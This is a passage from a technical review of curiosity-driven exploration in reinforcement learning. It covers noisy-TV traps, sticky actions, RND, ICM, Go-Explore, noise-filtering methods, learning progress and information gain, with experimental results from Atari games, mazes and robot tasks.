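The cause was sticky actions, the emulator's random repeats of a button press. When the character stands at the edge of a room, one extra step determines whether the next screen shows the old room or the new one. Because the repeats are random, the forward model can't predict the crossing. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall.

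Sticky actions affect the whole game, so why did the agent choose a doorway? Squared error offers an explanation. Suppose a repeated press happens with probability p and changes the next screen from A to B. The best single guess lies between the two, and its average squared error is

p(1 − p) · (distance between A and B)²

Almost everywhere in the game, images A and B differ only in that the character stands a few pixels further along, but at a doorway they show two different rooms. If the squared distance between them is 10 in most places and 1,000 at a doorway, and one press in ten repeats, the agent earns 0.9 in most places and 90 at the doorway. The emulator's randomness has 0.47 bits of entropy in both places, but it changes the screen much more at the doorway.

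A comparison by Jarrett and colleagues supports the view that sticky actions cause the problem. They trained BYOL-Explore, another agent rewarded for prediction errors, on Montezuma's Revenge with and without sticky actions. It explored the game well without them. When the emulator repeated one press in ten and curiosity was the only reward, the agent stopped making progress almost immediately. Adding the game score to its reward helped only a little.

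### Background noise and noise on demand

The leaves in the breeze and the channel button are both unpredictable, but they affect an agent differently. The leaves are background noise, which is there whatever the agent does, while the button produces action-triggered noise, which the agent causes. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) compares the first kind to a television that is already on and the second to giving the agent the remote control.

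Background noise should be harmless if it is the same everywhere, because it adds the same average amount to every policy's reward. If the noise comes from a particular place, such as a television on one wall, the agent has a reason to go there and stay. If the agent triggers the noise with an action, such as pressing a button, it can do so wherever it is, so the noise gives it no reason to go anywhere.

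Jarrett and colleagues tested these cases in a small maze, with curiosity as the agent's only reward. The agent saw only the 5 × 5 grid of squares around it and had to get past four movable blocks. A sensor behind each block recorded the agent's progress.

| Noise | BYOL-Explore | RND |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reached all four sensors | Reached all four sensors |
| The blocks drift about at random | Rarely got past the first two sensors | Explored the whole maze |
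| Static covers the view in about a quarter of all frames | Did worse than with drifting blocks | Did worse than with drifting blocks |
| Static covers the view whenever the agent does nothing | Did nothing, over and over | Did much worse |

The static in the third row affected the agent, although by the argument above it shouldn't have, since it appeared regardless of what the agent did. This is probably because a full layer of random pixels causes prediction errors so large that they obscure the small ones from an unfamiliar corner of the maze. The agent would need many samples to notice that one route gives slightly more reward than another. With only three runs per method, the exact ranking is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the agent in the last row stopped exploring as soon as it could make static by standing still.

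The intrinsic curiosity module has particular trouble with noise that the agent triggers. Its encoder records whatever helps identify the agent's action. A sudden change of picture is strong evidence that the agent has just pressed the channel button, so training favors recording the television.

Hou and colleagues measured how much noise reduces exploration in MountainCar, a simple task where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. An agent with inverse-dynamics features visited 91% of them. When the researchers added a control that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers, its coverage fell to 13%. RND's coverage fell from 46% to 28%. The test is harsh because the car stands still while the noise is on, so each use of the control also takes up a step the agent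 could have used to explore.

### When ignorance looks like chance

An agent can get stuck even if nothing in its world is random. Burda and colleagues say that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple model or hidden information can cause the same problem.

For example, if the button's 256 images come in a fixed but scrambled order, a forward model with enough capacity can memorise which image follows which. Each of the 256 transitions then produces surprise only once, for a total of 2,048 bits. After that the button gives no reward, so the screen is like a longer version of the corridor. A model that is too small to store the order, or that trains too poorly to find it, does no better than guessing, so each press continues to give about 8 bits of reward, as if the images were random.

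Missing information has the same effect as randomness, because a model can't reliably predict even a regular event without the relevant inputs. Suppose a door opens on every second push. A forward model whose only input is the current image of the closed door can do no better than give each outcome a probability of one half, so every push earns the agent a reward of 1 bit, however often it tries. If the model's input also includes the result of the last push, it predicts the door perfectly and the reward disappears.

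Mavor-Parker and colleagues express this with a standard formula from statistics:

average squared error = noise + bias + variance

An agent's prediction error combines noise, bias and variance. Noise is error caused by randomness in the world. Bias is error caused by using the wrong kind of model, such as one too small to learn a complicated pattern. Variance is error caused by having seen too few examples, so it shrinks as the agent gathers more. A curious agent ought to look for variance, but it observes only the total error, which can be large even when variance is close to zero.

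They also found this behavior in an unmodified Atari game, Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, robs banks and can drop dynamite to destroy police cars. Whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks are in new places. An agent with inverse-dynamics features and no reward from the game learned to leave and re-enter the maze endlessly while dropping dynamite. It couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

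Bank Heist may not contain any true randomness. Mavor-Parker and colleagues note that Atari games are deterministic, so the positions of the banks presumably depend on something in the console's memory that the screen doesn't show. A forward model given only the screen would still be unable to predict the positions any better than if they were random.

The agent's score went up while it was stuck, because banks sometimes reappeared directly under the car and the agent robbed them without trying. Meanwhile, it covered much less of the maze in each game. Anyone who judged the agent by its score would have concluded that curiosity was working. Most evidence for curiosity in Atari games consists of such scores, including the finding that curious agents beat random play in 75% of games. In some of those games, the agent could also have scored while stuck.

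## Does curiosity misfire when nothing is random?

A novelty reward can misdirect an agent even when nothing in its environment is random. The clearest examples involve random network distillation (RND), because its reward depends on how unfamiliar a screen is, not on whether the next one is predictable.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues found that once the RND agent has collected all the points it can reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often jumps back and forth over a moving skull, steps between laser gates, or gets on and off bridges that disappear. They called this "dancing with skulls" and noticed similar behaviour in Pitfall.

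They suggest that the agent may do this because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience, which makes them more rewarding than safe states. But a rare state isn't necessarily useful, since jumping over the same skull again doesn't open a door or lead to a new room.

A record of one game supports this explanation. Burda and colleagues plotted the curiosity reward during the first game in which an agent picked up a torch, after passing through 17 rooms. Of the spikes they labelled, eight came from narrow escapes from enemies, four from lost lives, three from difficult obstacles and only two from picking up an object. The torch produced a large spike because the agent had never touched it before. The smaller spikes came from fairly rare events that the agent had already experienced several times.

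Rarity doesn't fully explain why the agent keeps jumping over the skull, since each jump makes the skull more familiar and should shrink the reward. Two design choices may help the behavior persist. RND rescales the reward, which partly makes up for the shrinking, and the agent loses little future curiosity reward when it dies. Burda and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

### Spending the keys too early

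The same agent fails to save keys for the last two doors of the level, because opening an easier door earns points immediately and the new rooms behind the last doors are too far in the future to give it much reason to wait. Burda and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for curiosity, so if those rooms are 500 steps away, their novelty counts for less than 1% of its full value when the agent decides whether to use a key.

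Raising the discount factor for game points to 0.999, which makes the agent look further ahead, helped a lot, but doing the same for curiosity rewards made the results worse. One possible reason is that curiosity rewards keep shrinking during training, so an estimate of rewards hundreds of steps away is soon out of date.

Another, more basic obstacle is that an intrinsic reward can guide an agent only after the agent has found it, as the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) points out. An agent that always spends its keys early never sees the last rooms, so it can't learn that they are worth waiting for.

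### Detachment and derailment

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) suggests two other reasons, termed detachment and derailment, why curious agents do badly in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall.

Detachment means losing track of a promising area. Suppose an agent starts every game between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, using up the novelty reward there. Then a few random actions take it into the east maze, which it explores completely. The other half of the west maze would still give plenty of reward, but nothing leads the agent back, because the path there no longer gives any reward and the agent's neural network has probably forgotten the route. Letting the reward slowly grow again wouldn't reliably help, because the agent could lose track of the same area again.

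*PC-PG* (2020) describes an experiment much like this. The agent's first action sends it into one of two corridors, where nine of the ten actions at each step lead to a dead end. One corridor ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2, so the agent has to explore both to learn which is better. With corridors of 5 to 15 steps, an agent using RND succeeded in only 40% to 55% of 20 runs. It could reach the end of one corridor, but its policy soon stopped varying and it didn't go back to explore the other. A method that stored its earlier policies and rewarded the agent for going where those policies rarely went succeeded every time. Forgetting may not be the only cause of RND's failures, since the reward at the end of the first corridor the agent explored also gave it a reason to keep returning there.

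Derailment happens when an agent's own random actions stop it from getting back to a promising state. Curious agents still need some random actions, because they can't pursue a new state until they have come across it. Suppose a ledge is 200 precise actions away and a single random action ruins the attempt. If 5% of actions are random, the agent reaches the ledge about once in 28,000 attempts. At 1%, it succeeds about 13% of the time but explores little once it arrives.

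*First return, then explore* reports evidence of derailment in an experiment where a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a shelf. Agents with a count bonus never completed the task in a billion frames. The agent discovered how to grasp the object in all 20 runs, but in 18 of them it touched the object at least ten times as often as it grasped it. Because grasps were rare, they earned a high bonus, yet the agent seldom repeated them. This fits derailment, although an algorithm that was bad at learning precise movements might produce the same pattern.

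### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore, the remedy that Ecoffet and colleagues tested, keeps an archive of the states it has reached and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a state from the archive, usually favouring those it has rarely visited or that recently led somewhere new.
2. It goes back to that state without taking any exploratory actions. In most of the experiments, it does this by restoring a saved copy of the game.
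3. It explores from there, usually by acting at random.
4. It adds any new states to the archive, along with the actions that led to them.

The archive prevents detachment, and returning without random actions prevents derailment. Ecoffet and colleagues compare an ordinary curious agent to someone searching a dark house with a flashlight, and Go-Explore to someone turning on the lights room by room. After exploration, a neural network learns to follow the best routes reliably, even when the emulator randomly repeats button presses.

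*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) replaces the archive with copies of the game that run in parallel, all playing at random. When the player dies in one copy, the program resets it to match the surviving copy with the highest score, using RND to break ties in favour of unfamiliar screens. A policy then learns from the best routes, as in Go-Explore.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
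|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore without saved games, given game-specific information | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | 101,972 |
| Go-Explore with saved games, given game-specific information | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

Restoring saved games is a large advantage in itself, so these scores don't prove that detachment and derailment caused the earlier failures. That advantage can't explain the whole improvement, because the version without saved games had to play its way back to each state and still did far better than RND. But the researchers also gave that version the player's room and position within it.

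In Montezuma's Revenge, the game-specific information also included the player's keys, so holding two keys in a room counted as a different state from holding one there. In the version with saved games, Go-Explore also preferred the states with the most keys. Unlike RND, it then had a reason to save keys for later, but only because the researchers had supplied it.

Mhammedi and Cohan's result is perhaps more informative about curiosity. When they removed the RND signal, exploration failed. RND therefore measured novelty well enough to guide a search through these games, and the weakness was in training a policy to maximise it. Their method depends on restoring earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but usually impractical with a physical robot.

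### When old places become surprising again

A bonus based on exact visit counts can only fall, because the counts never go down, but a bonus based on a neural network can rise again through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new screens damages what the network has learned about old ones. If a forward model forgets how a room works, it will make prediction errors there again, and the agent will earn reward for going back.

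Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, tested RND in Jamesbond, an Atari game in which the player can only move forward. The curiosity reward for the opening screen kept rising during training, even though every game starts with that screen and it should soon have become the most familiar one.

They reproduced the effect in a 10 × 10 grid where each square had its own fixed pattern. The agent started in the middle, moved at random and couldn't return to the starting square until the next episode. With episodes of 200 steps, RND's error on the starting square kept falling. When each episode was longer than the last, the error rose, because the predictor trained on other squares for longer before seeing the starting square again. The same probably happens in Jamesbond, where an agent survives longer as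 it improves.

Hwang and colleagues measured the harm by giving an agent a count bonus and making the counts fade. In a maze of six rooms, an agent with permanent counts earned an average reward of about 0.6. When the counts shrank by 0.1% at every iteration, the agent earned almost nothing. At that rate, a state that the agent doesn't revisit loses half its count in about 700 iterations and 99.9% in about 7,000.

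Their remedy saves the current curiosity network when surprise jumps, starts a new one, and brings back the old one when the agent returns to a similar screen. The average score in Jamesbond rose from 2,946 with RND to 13,073. The method beat RND in eight of 16 games but did worse in Montezuma's Revenge, possibly because it divided the game in the wrong places.

*A Real-Time Novelty Detector for a Mobile Robot* describes the same kind of forgetting in a physical robot. The robot explored an area with sonar until it detected nothing new. The researchers then opened a door and let the robot learn about the open doorway in three trials. After each trial, they closed the door and tested the robot without letting it learn. The robot recognised the closed door at first, but rated it as more novel with each test.

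Retraining on old experience can prevent forgetting. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), curious agents learned about an object that the researchers later removed. The agents' world models showed no sign of forgetting the object as long as the agents kept a store of past experience to train on. When the researchers emptied one agent's store, its model's error on the object rose sharply.

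*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) requires that a state never count as new twice, because otherwise an agent could earn reward indefinitely by cycling through a few states. Its agents explore computer programs and earn a reward only when they make a piece of code run for the first time. A program can record exactly which code has run, but a robot exploring a building has no equivalent record.

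### When novelty has little to do with the goal

Even an agent with a perfect memory will do badly at a task if progress doesn't lead to anything new. In the study of 54 environments, curious agents did worse than random play in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues even saw some agents that seemed to minimise their score. They say such failures happen when the score has little to do with exploration or when the agent explores inefficiently. The first cause seems plausible in these two games, since neither has much territory to discover. In Atlantis the player fires fixed guns at passing ships, and Ice Hockey takes place on a single rink.

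Curiosity can also hurt performance when the agent does receive the score. In the same study, adding a small curiosity reward raised the average score in four of five games with sparse rewards, but in Private Eye it lowered the average from about 5,020 to 3,037. The researchers did only three runs and hadn't tuned the weight β. RND raised the score in Private Eye, so curiosity doesn't always hurt performance in that game.

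In Pong, a point ends the rally, so an agent that maximises bounces gains little by scoring. The curiosity-driven agent's games against the computer grew longer during training while its score levelled off. Burda and colleagues concluded that it was maximising bounces rather than points.

In the version with two curious players, a single agent controlled both paddles, so the score had no meaning and the agent had no reason to win. It learned to return the ball extremely well, and its rallies were so long that they broke the emulator.

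## Can noise be filtered out of the reward?

Several designs keep the reward for surprise or novelty but try to remove the part caused by noise. Some filter the observation before the forward model makes its prediction, some change what the agent has to predict, and others estimate the noise and subtract it. All of them have difficulty separating noise from unfamiliar things, because both cause large prediction errors at first and the agent isn't told which one caused an error.

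### Ignoring what the agent doesn't control

The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) filters the observation through an encoder trained only to produce features that identify the agent's actions. Jarrett and colleagues note that such features can filter out noise unrelated to those actions, such as leaves in a breeze, but may fail when an action triggers the noise, such as pressing a button that changes a TV's channel.

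An ordinary control can have the same effect. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) tested ICM in randomly generated 3D mazes with the simulator's standard controls, which include a fire button. In the mazes where goals were hardest to reach, the agent learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. The researchers also measured how much of a maze each agent covered when there was no task reward. ICM scored 72, while an agent without curiosity, which moved more or less at random, scored 191.

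Removing the fire button raised ICM's score only to 87. Without it, the agent tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues suspect this happens because the agent can change its view most when it is close to a wall, which makes the next view harder to predict. Even a perfect noise filter wouldn't prevent this, because the walls aren't random.

ICM's filter can also remove too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include things that affect the agent even if it can't control them, such as another driver's car. But the other car's position is usually no more useful than the leaves for inferring the agent's last action, so training is no more likely to make the encoder record it. If the encoder leaves it out, the agent gets no curiosity reward for learning how traffic moves.

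### Giving every picture a fixed answer

Random network distillation (RND) changes the prediction target to a fixed function of the current screen, so even a random screen has one correct answer. This helps if a television shows only a few pictures, but not if it keeps showing new ones.

In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, a later version of their paper on stochastic traps, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) tested random network distillation (RND) in MiniGrid, a simple simulator of rooms and doors. They gave the agent an action that only replaced about half of its next observation with random numbers. RND explored well without this action and poorly with it.

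A predictor that generalised better might not help, because it could also predict correctly in an unfamiliar room. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback of RND, because the reward fades as the predictor adapts. The other drawback it lists is that RND works only if the random network starts with suitable weights. In the noise-free version of Jarrett and colleagues' small maze, RND eventually ran out of new things to find, and its performance suddenly dropped as a result.

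### Paying for distance

Savinov and colleagues proposed a reward that doesn't depend on prediction errors. Their method, episodic curiosity, pays the agent only for observations that are many steps away from those it remembers. A new television picture is one step away from the previous one, so it should earn nothing. At each step, the method does the following:

1. A network compresses the current view into 512 numbers.
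2. A second network, the comparator, compares the result with up to 200 stored views from the same episode. For each one, it estimates the probability that the two views are no more than about five steps apart.
3. The method combines these estimates into a single familiarity score C between 0 and 1. It uses a value near the top of the list, because the very highest is too often a mistake.
4. The agent receives a bonus of α(0.5 − C), where α is a scaling factor. If the bonus is positive, the view goes into memory.

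A familiar view with C = 0.9 therefore gives the agent a bonus of −0.4α, and a distant one with C = 0.1 gives it 0.4α. The memory starts empty in every episode. Both networks learn from the agent's own records, with pairs of views a few steps apart labelled "near" and pairs much further apart labelled "far".

In the main test, agents had two minutes to reach a goal in a random maze as often as they could, for 10 points each time. The researchers then covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television. The table shows average scores over 30 runs for the mazes where the agent never started in the same room as the goal. The last row shows a comparison method that used the agent's true coordinates to reward it for covering new ground.

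| Bonus | No television | Static that changes at every step | Static that changes when the agent presses a button | 30 pictures that the agent can switch between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| ICM | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Episodic curiosity | 40.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 16.8 |
| True coordinates | 54.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 | 36.3 |

Episodic curiosity beat ICM in every version, and the fire button didn't distract it in the same way, but its score still fell sharply. The agent in the last row has a bonus based on coordinates, which the television can't affect, yet its score also fell by about a third, presumably because it could see less of the maze. Episodic curiosity lost about the same share, 36%, when the static changed by itself, so the static probably had little effect on its bonus. It lost 69% when the agent controlled the static, which suggests that the static then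 disrupted the bonus itself.

One possible reason is that each pattern stays on the screen until the next button press, so two views with the same pattern are usually close in time. The comparator may therefore learn to estimate distance partly from the pattern. Pressing the button would then change the pattern, make the agent's surroundings look far away, and earn the agent a bonus.

Episodic curiosity also gives no immediate reward for real discoveries that take a single step. Picking up a key leaves the agent one step from where it was, just as changing the channel does. The key leads to a reward only if the agent later uses it to reach somewhere distant.

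### Subtracting the expected error

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own method, the aleatoric mapping agent, leaves the noise in the observation and subtracts it from the reward. The forward model makes two predictions for each pixel: its brightness and its variance, which is the squared error the model expects to make. The intrinsic reward is

r_i = squared error − w · predicted variance

where both terms are sums over all pixels and w is a weight, usually 1 or 2.

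On the screen of 200 random black-or-white pixels, the squared errors always add up to 50. If w = 1 and the model has learned to predict the correct variance of 0.25 per pixel, the subtracted term is also 50 and the reward is zero. If the model predicts a variance of only 0.2, the agent still receives a reward of 10 on every frame and may never leave. If w = 2 and the predicted variance is correct, the reward is -50 on every frame, so the agent will avoid the screen even if the way to a new room leads past it.

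The model never sees the true variance, so it has to learn this from its own errors. Training minimises

squared error / v + c · log v

where v is the predicted variance and c is a constant that the researchers call the uncertainty budget. When errors are large, a larger v makes the first term smaller, and the second term stops v from growing without limit. The average total is smallest when

v = average squared error / c

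With c = 1, the model therefore learns to predict its own average squared error, whether that error comes from noise or ignorance. The method works if the agent's ignorance produces errors larger than the model has learned to predict, as it should when the agent enters a new room.

The researchers first tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits. The same image always followed a 0, and a random digit from 2 to 9 followed a 1. An ordinary forward model kept giving much larger rewards for the random pairs. With the variance subtracted, both kinds of pair ended up with the same reward.

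In MiniGrid, the television stopped the agent with a plain prediction-error reward from exploring but hardly affected the aleatoric mapping agent. An ensemble method, which trains several forward models and rewards the agent when their predictions disagree, also performed well despite the television.

Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders were harder tests, in which the television showed random photographs and curiosity was the agents' only reward. This time the television trapped the ensemble, along with RND and the agents using inverse-dynamics features or raw pixels. Mavor-Parker and colleagues conclude that RND and ensembles no longer measure epistemic uncertainty properly when a trap contains too many new pictures. The aleatoric mapping agent did much better than all of them. Without the television, though, RND and inverse-dynamics features did better than the aleatoric mapping agent,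 probably because it had to predict raw pixels.

In Bank Heist, variance subtraction worked as Mavor-Parker and colleagues intended, but the game score did not reflect this. An agent with inverse-dynamics features stopped repeatedly leaving and re-entering the maze and covered more ground, but they report that its score was poor. A version that predicted pixels learned not to rob banks at all, so the police never chased it and its games became extremely long. Two of its five runs explored the maze extremely well, two did well and one stopped exploring.

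The method can also be sensitive to its settings. In MiniGrid, adding the television reduced the number of new states the agent visited from 100 to 92 with c = 0.1, but from 85 to 5 with c = 1. By the formula above, c = 0.1 pushes the predicted variance towards ten times the average squared error, so the filter worked only with a setting that tends to overestimate the noise. To compensate, the researchers replaced negative rewards with zero. The settings mattered less in Mario.

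Mavor-Parker and colleagues chose these settings by testing agents both with and without the television. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a designer who doesn't know what noise an agent will encounter can't choose settings this way.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues' method, curiosity in hindsight, doesn't estimate how much noise there is. They explain it with a bet on a die. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss. But once they know that the die showed a four, the loss makes complete sense, so losing doesn't mean that they misunderstand the game. The method rewards the agent only for outcomes that its model can't explain even afterwards. It uses three networks:

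1. After each step, a generator looks at the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of 256 numbers called the hindsight vector.
2. A reconstructor receives the state, the action and the hindsight vector, and tries to reproduce the outcome. In practice, its squared error is almost the whole reward.
3. A critic tries to match each vector to the state and action it came from. The generator trains to make this impossible.

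Suppose a button shows one of 256 equally likely images. The hindsight vector can contain the image's number, which lets the reconstructor reproduce the image, so the agent soon earns nothing for pressing the button. In a corridor, the next view depends only on where the agent is and what it does. If the vector described that view, the critic could infer where the agent had been. The generator therefore has to leave the view out of the vector, and the agent keeps earning reward until the reconstructor has learned the corridor.

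Jarrett and colleagues added this to BYOL-Explore. In their small maze, the new version explored about as well with each kind of noise as without any. It took slightly longer to adapt when static covered a quarter of all frames, but static that the agent could trigger by standing still didn't trap it.

In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, the filtered agent explored most of the rooms with curiosity as its only reward, while the unfiltered version stopped making progress almost immediately. Without sticky actions, the two versions explored equally well. The filtered agent also performed better when drifting noise covered the whole screen and the agent's actions changed how fast it drifted.

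The new version improved on the original in most of the ten hardest Atari exploration games, although the researchers did only one run per game. It also scored far higher in Bank Heist, but that result is harder to interpret because Mavor-Parker and colleagues had seen a stuck agent's score rise in that game. The number of rooms visited in Montezuma's Revenge is better evidence because it measures exploration directly.

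The method fails if the hindsight vector contains too much information. If the vector copied the outcome, the reconstruction would be perfect and the reward would vanish before the agent had explored anything. In Montezuma's Revenge, even a small leak of information into the vector could do damage, because much of the screen depends only on which of the 24 rooms the agent is in, and fewer than 5 bits are enough to identify the room. Jarrett and colleagues found some leakage in their experiments. In the game without sticky actions, agents given only the curiosity reward explored less when training penalised leaks less strongly.

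A vector that is too short can't hold all the noise, so the rest stays in the reward. A very long one may slow learning. The right length depends on how much randomness the environment contains, which designers rarely know. Jarrett and colleagues used a vector of 256 numbers in every environment.

### Mistaking ignorance for noise

A filter has to recognise noise before the agent has wasted much of its training on it. Hou and colleagues, who retested several of these methods in 2025, doubt that most filters can. They argue that the methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or huge amounts of data, so noise dominates early exploration. Mavor-Parker and colleagues note that their own variance estimates may be unreliable on unfamiliar data, which would make the correction least trustworthy in the places a curious agent is supposed to visit.

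The successful tests suggest that a filter can sometimes learn fast enough, but most of those tests were fairly easy. When a single button produces all the static or photographs, the filter only has to learn that large errors follow that button.

*Curiosity-Critic* gives a reason to expect that noise can be recognized early. It also subtracts an expected error from the reward, but a separate network learns to estimate that error from the world model's remaining error just after training on each example. Learning how hard something is to predict should be easier than learning to predict it, so this network should settle before the world model does. It did so in the grid that was half learnable and half noise. The resulting world model was more accurate than those trained with prediction-error rewards, count bonuses or RND.

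But a filter that learns this quickly may also reject things that are merely hard to learn. For example, the forward model can only guess during the first 256 presses of the button whose 256 images come in a fixed but scrambled order. A network that predicts the size of the error may learn in that time to predict a large error for every press. Subtracting the expected error then cancels the reward, and the agent may leave before the images start to repeat and the order becomes learnable. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error would have stayed and, with a large enough model, learned the order.

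The *Curiosity-Critic* grid couldn't reveal this mistake, because nothing in it was learnable but looked random at first.

*Curiosity-Critic* acknowledges that its estimate also includes errors caused by the model's limits, and describes ignoring them as an efficient use of limited capacity. Jarrett and colleagues similarly expect the hindsight vector to absorb some of a weak model's errors, which they consider helpful because such errors can trap an agent just as noise does. Ignoring these errors makes sense if the model will never improve, but if a better model could have learned the patterns behind them, the filter has steered the agent away from the data that model would need.

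As a realistic example of action-triggered noise, Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that gets distracted watching a second robot because it doesn't understand the second robot's goal. The second robot's movements look random only to an observer that hasn't worked out that goal. If a filter soon stopped rewarding the first robot for watching, it would go back to exploring the warehouse but might never learn what the second robot was doing.

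## Does rewarding learning instead of surprise work?

A noise filter is meant to correct a reward for surprise, whereas Schmidhuber's second proposal from 1991 was to reward improvement instead. Researchers measure improvement mainly as learning progress or information gain. Both are easy to define but hard to compute for a large neural network, so results depend heavily on how they are approximated.

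### Two measures of learning

Learning progress is the fall in the agent's prediction error over time:

learning progress = earlier error − current error

If the error for opening doors falls from 10 to 6 over a hundred attempts, the learning progress is 4. If the error in front of a television stays at 50, the learning progress is 0.

Information gain measures changes in beliefs. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about how its world works, and an observation shifts these probabilities. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old beliefs and the new ones:

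information gain = Σ p_new(h) · log( p_new(h) / p_old(h) )

The sum covers every hypothesis h. An observation that leaves all the probabilities unchanged has an information gain of zero, and one that settles a question with two equally likely answers has a gain of 1 bit.

When the agent chooses an action, it doesn't yet know what it will observe, so it has to use the average gain over all possible observations. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, use a standard identity for this:

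expected information gain = total uncertainty − average uncertainty under each hypothesis

Both terms on the right are entropies of the next observation. The total measures all of the agent's uncertainty about that observation. The subtracted term measures aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The difference is epistemic uncertainty, and a reward for information gain includes only this part.

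### The corridor and the screen again

In the earlier example, the model already assigned equal probability to the button's 256 images, so it had nothing to learn there. Suppose instead that the agent initially considers each corridor step, and the screen, equally likely to show the same image every time or a random image each time. The agent also doesn't know which image a step or the screen would show if its image were fixed.

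The first look has a surprisal of 8 bits in either place. It can't tell the agent whether the image is fixed, so the odds stay even. But the agent now knows which image it would have to be. The probability of "always this image" rises from 1/512 to 1/2, while the probability of "random" stays at 1/2. The information gain is

½ · log₂(½ ÷ 1/512) + ½ · log₂(½ ÷ ½) = 4 + 0 = 4 bits

The identity gives the same answer. The total uncertainty is 8 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 0 bits if the image is fixed and 8 bits if it is random, which averages to 4 bits.

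On the second look, the same image appears again in the corridor. This would happen by chance only once in 256 times, so the probability of "always this image" rises to 99.6%. At the screen, a different image almost certainly appears, which rules that hypothesis out.

| Look | Corridor: surprisal | Corridor: information gain | Screen: surprisal | Screen: information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
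| Second | 0.99 | 0.96 | 9 | 1 |
| Third | 0.006 | 0.006 | 8 | 0 |

The agent earns a total of about 5 bits from each of the ten corridor steps and about 5 bits from the screen, no matter how often it looks. The corridor is therefore worth about 50 bits, ten times as much as the screen. If the reward were surprisal, the agent would earn 8 bits from the screen with every press, without limit.

The agent still earns 4 bits for its first look at the screen, even though it will never need the image. Information gain counts every change in belief, including one that the next observation reverses. If the agent started from even odds at every new television, a building with a hundred of them would be worth 500 bits, far more than the corridor. To avoid this, the agent has to carry over what it learned from one television to the next.

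This calculation is exact because there are only 257 hypotheses. In a neural network, every possible setting of the weights is a hypothesis, and no computer can update a separate probability for each one.

### Comparing like with like

Learning progress seems easier to measure, since the agent only needs a record of its errors, but those errors can also fall when it switches activities. If a robot keeps failing to predict what happens when it grips an object and then turns to face a blank wall, its recent error drops sharply although it has learned nothing. A robot rewarded for this drop can get more reward by switching between activities than by practising any of them.

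Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, a robot-learning method from 2007, avoids this by splitting the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and actions. Each region has its own predictor and list of past errors. The robot compares each region's recent average error with its average a little earlier, and usually chooses the action whose region shows the largest drop.

In a simulated test, a wheeled robot controlled a toy by making sounds and tried to predict its distance from the toy. Some sounds made the toy jump to the robot, which was easy to learn. Others made the toy stand still, which was harder because the distance then depended on the robot's wheel speeds. A third set made the toy move at random. The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the easy sounds and later moved on to the harder ones. Schmidhuber had wanted a curious agent to learn in this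 order. The robot mostly avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random.

The robot observed only one distance, which made similar situations easy to group. *GRIMGEP*, a method for agents that choose their own goals from images, addresses the problem that learning progress often fails to identify uncontrollable distractions when the agent has only raw images. Learning progress works better when designers supply the features.

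Researchers also disagree about whether a rise in error should earn reward. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, favour rewarding the size of the change, whether error rises or falls. A rise can mean that the world has changed or that the model has forgotten something, and either may deserve attention. But absolute values make careful grouping more important, because a robot that compared its error when gripping with its error when staring at the wall would earn reward for switching in either direction.

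### A network with beliefs about its own weights

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximated information gain for a neural network. Their forward model is a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a bell curve instead of a single number. The centre of the curve is the best estimate of the weight, and its width reflects how uncertain that estimate is. After each step, the method works out how the new observation would change the curves, and the agent receives

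r = r_e + η · (divergence between the old curves and the new ones)

where η plays the role of β. For bell curves the divergence is simple to compute. If a curve moves without changing its width, its contribution is

½ · (distance moved ÷ width)²

A move of one full width adds 0.5. If the curve were ten times wider, the same move would add only 0.005, because the agent would already have been unsure about that weight.

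Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on MountainCar and two other control tasks where the only reward came from reaching a distant goal. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never succeeded, and agents rewarded for the Bayesian network's prediction error also did badly. VIME agents reached the goal in most cases. Houthooft and colleagues ran each method ten times, so the advantage is fairly convincing. But none of the tasks had a television or anything like one, so the results don't show that VIME resists noise.

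"VIME: Variational Information Maximizing Exploration" also connects information gain to another of Schmidhuber's definitions of curiosity, in which an agent seeks to improve how well it can compress its history. Under ideal conditions, this improvement equals the KL divergence used to measure information gain, but with the old and new beliefs swapped. Swapping them made no significant difference in the experiments.

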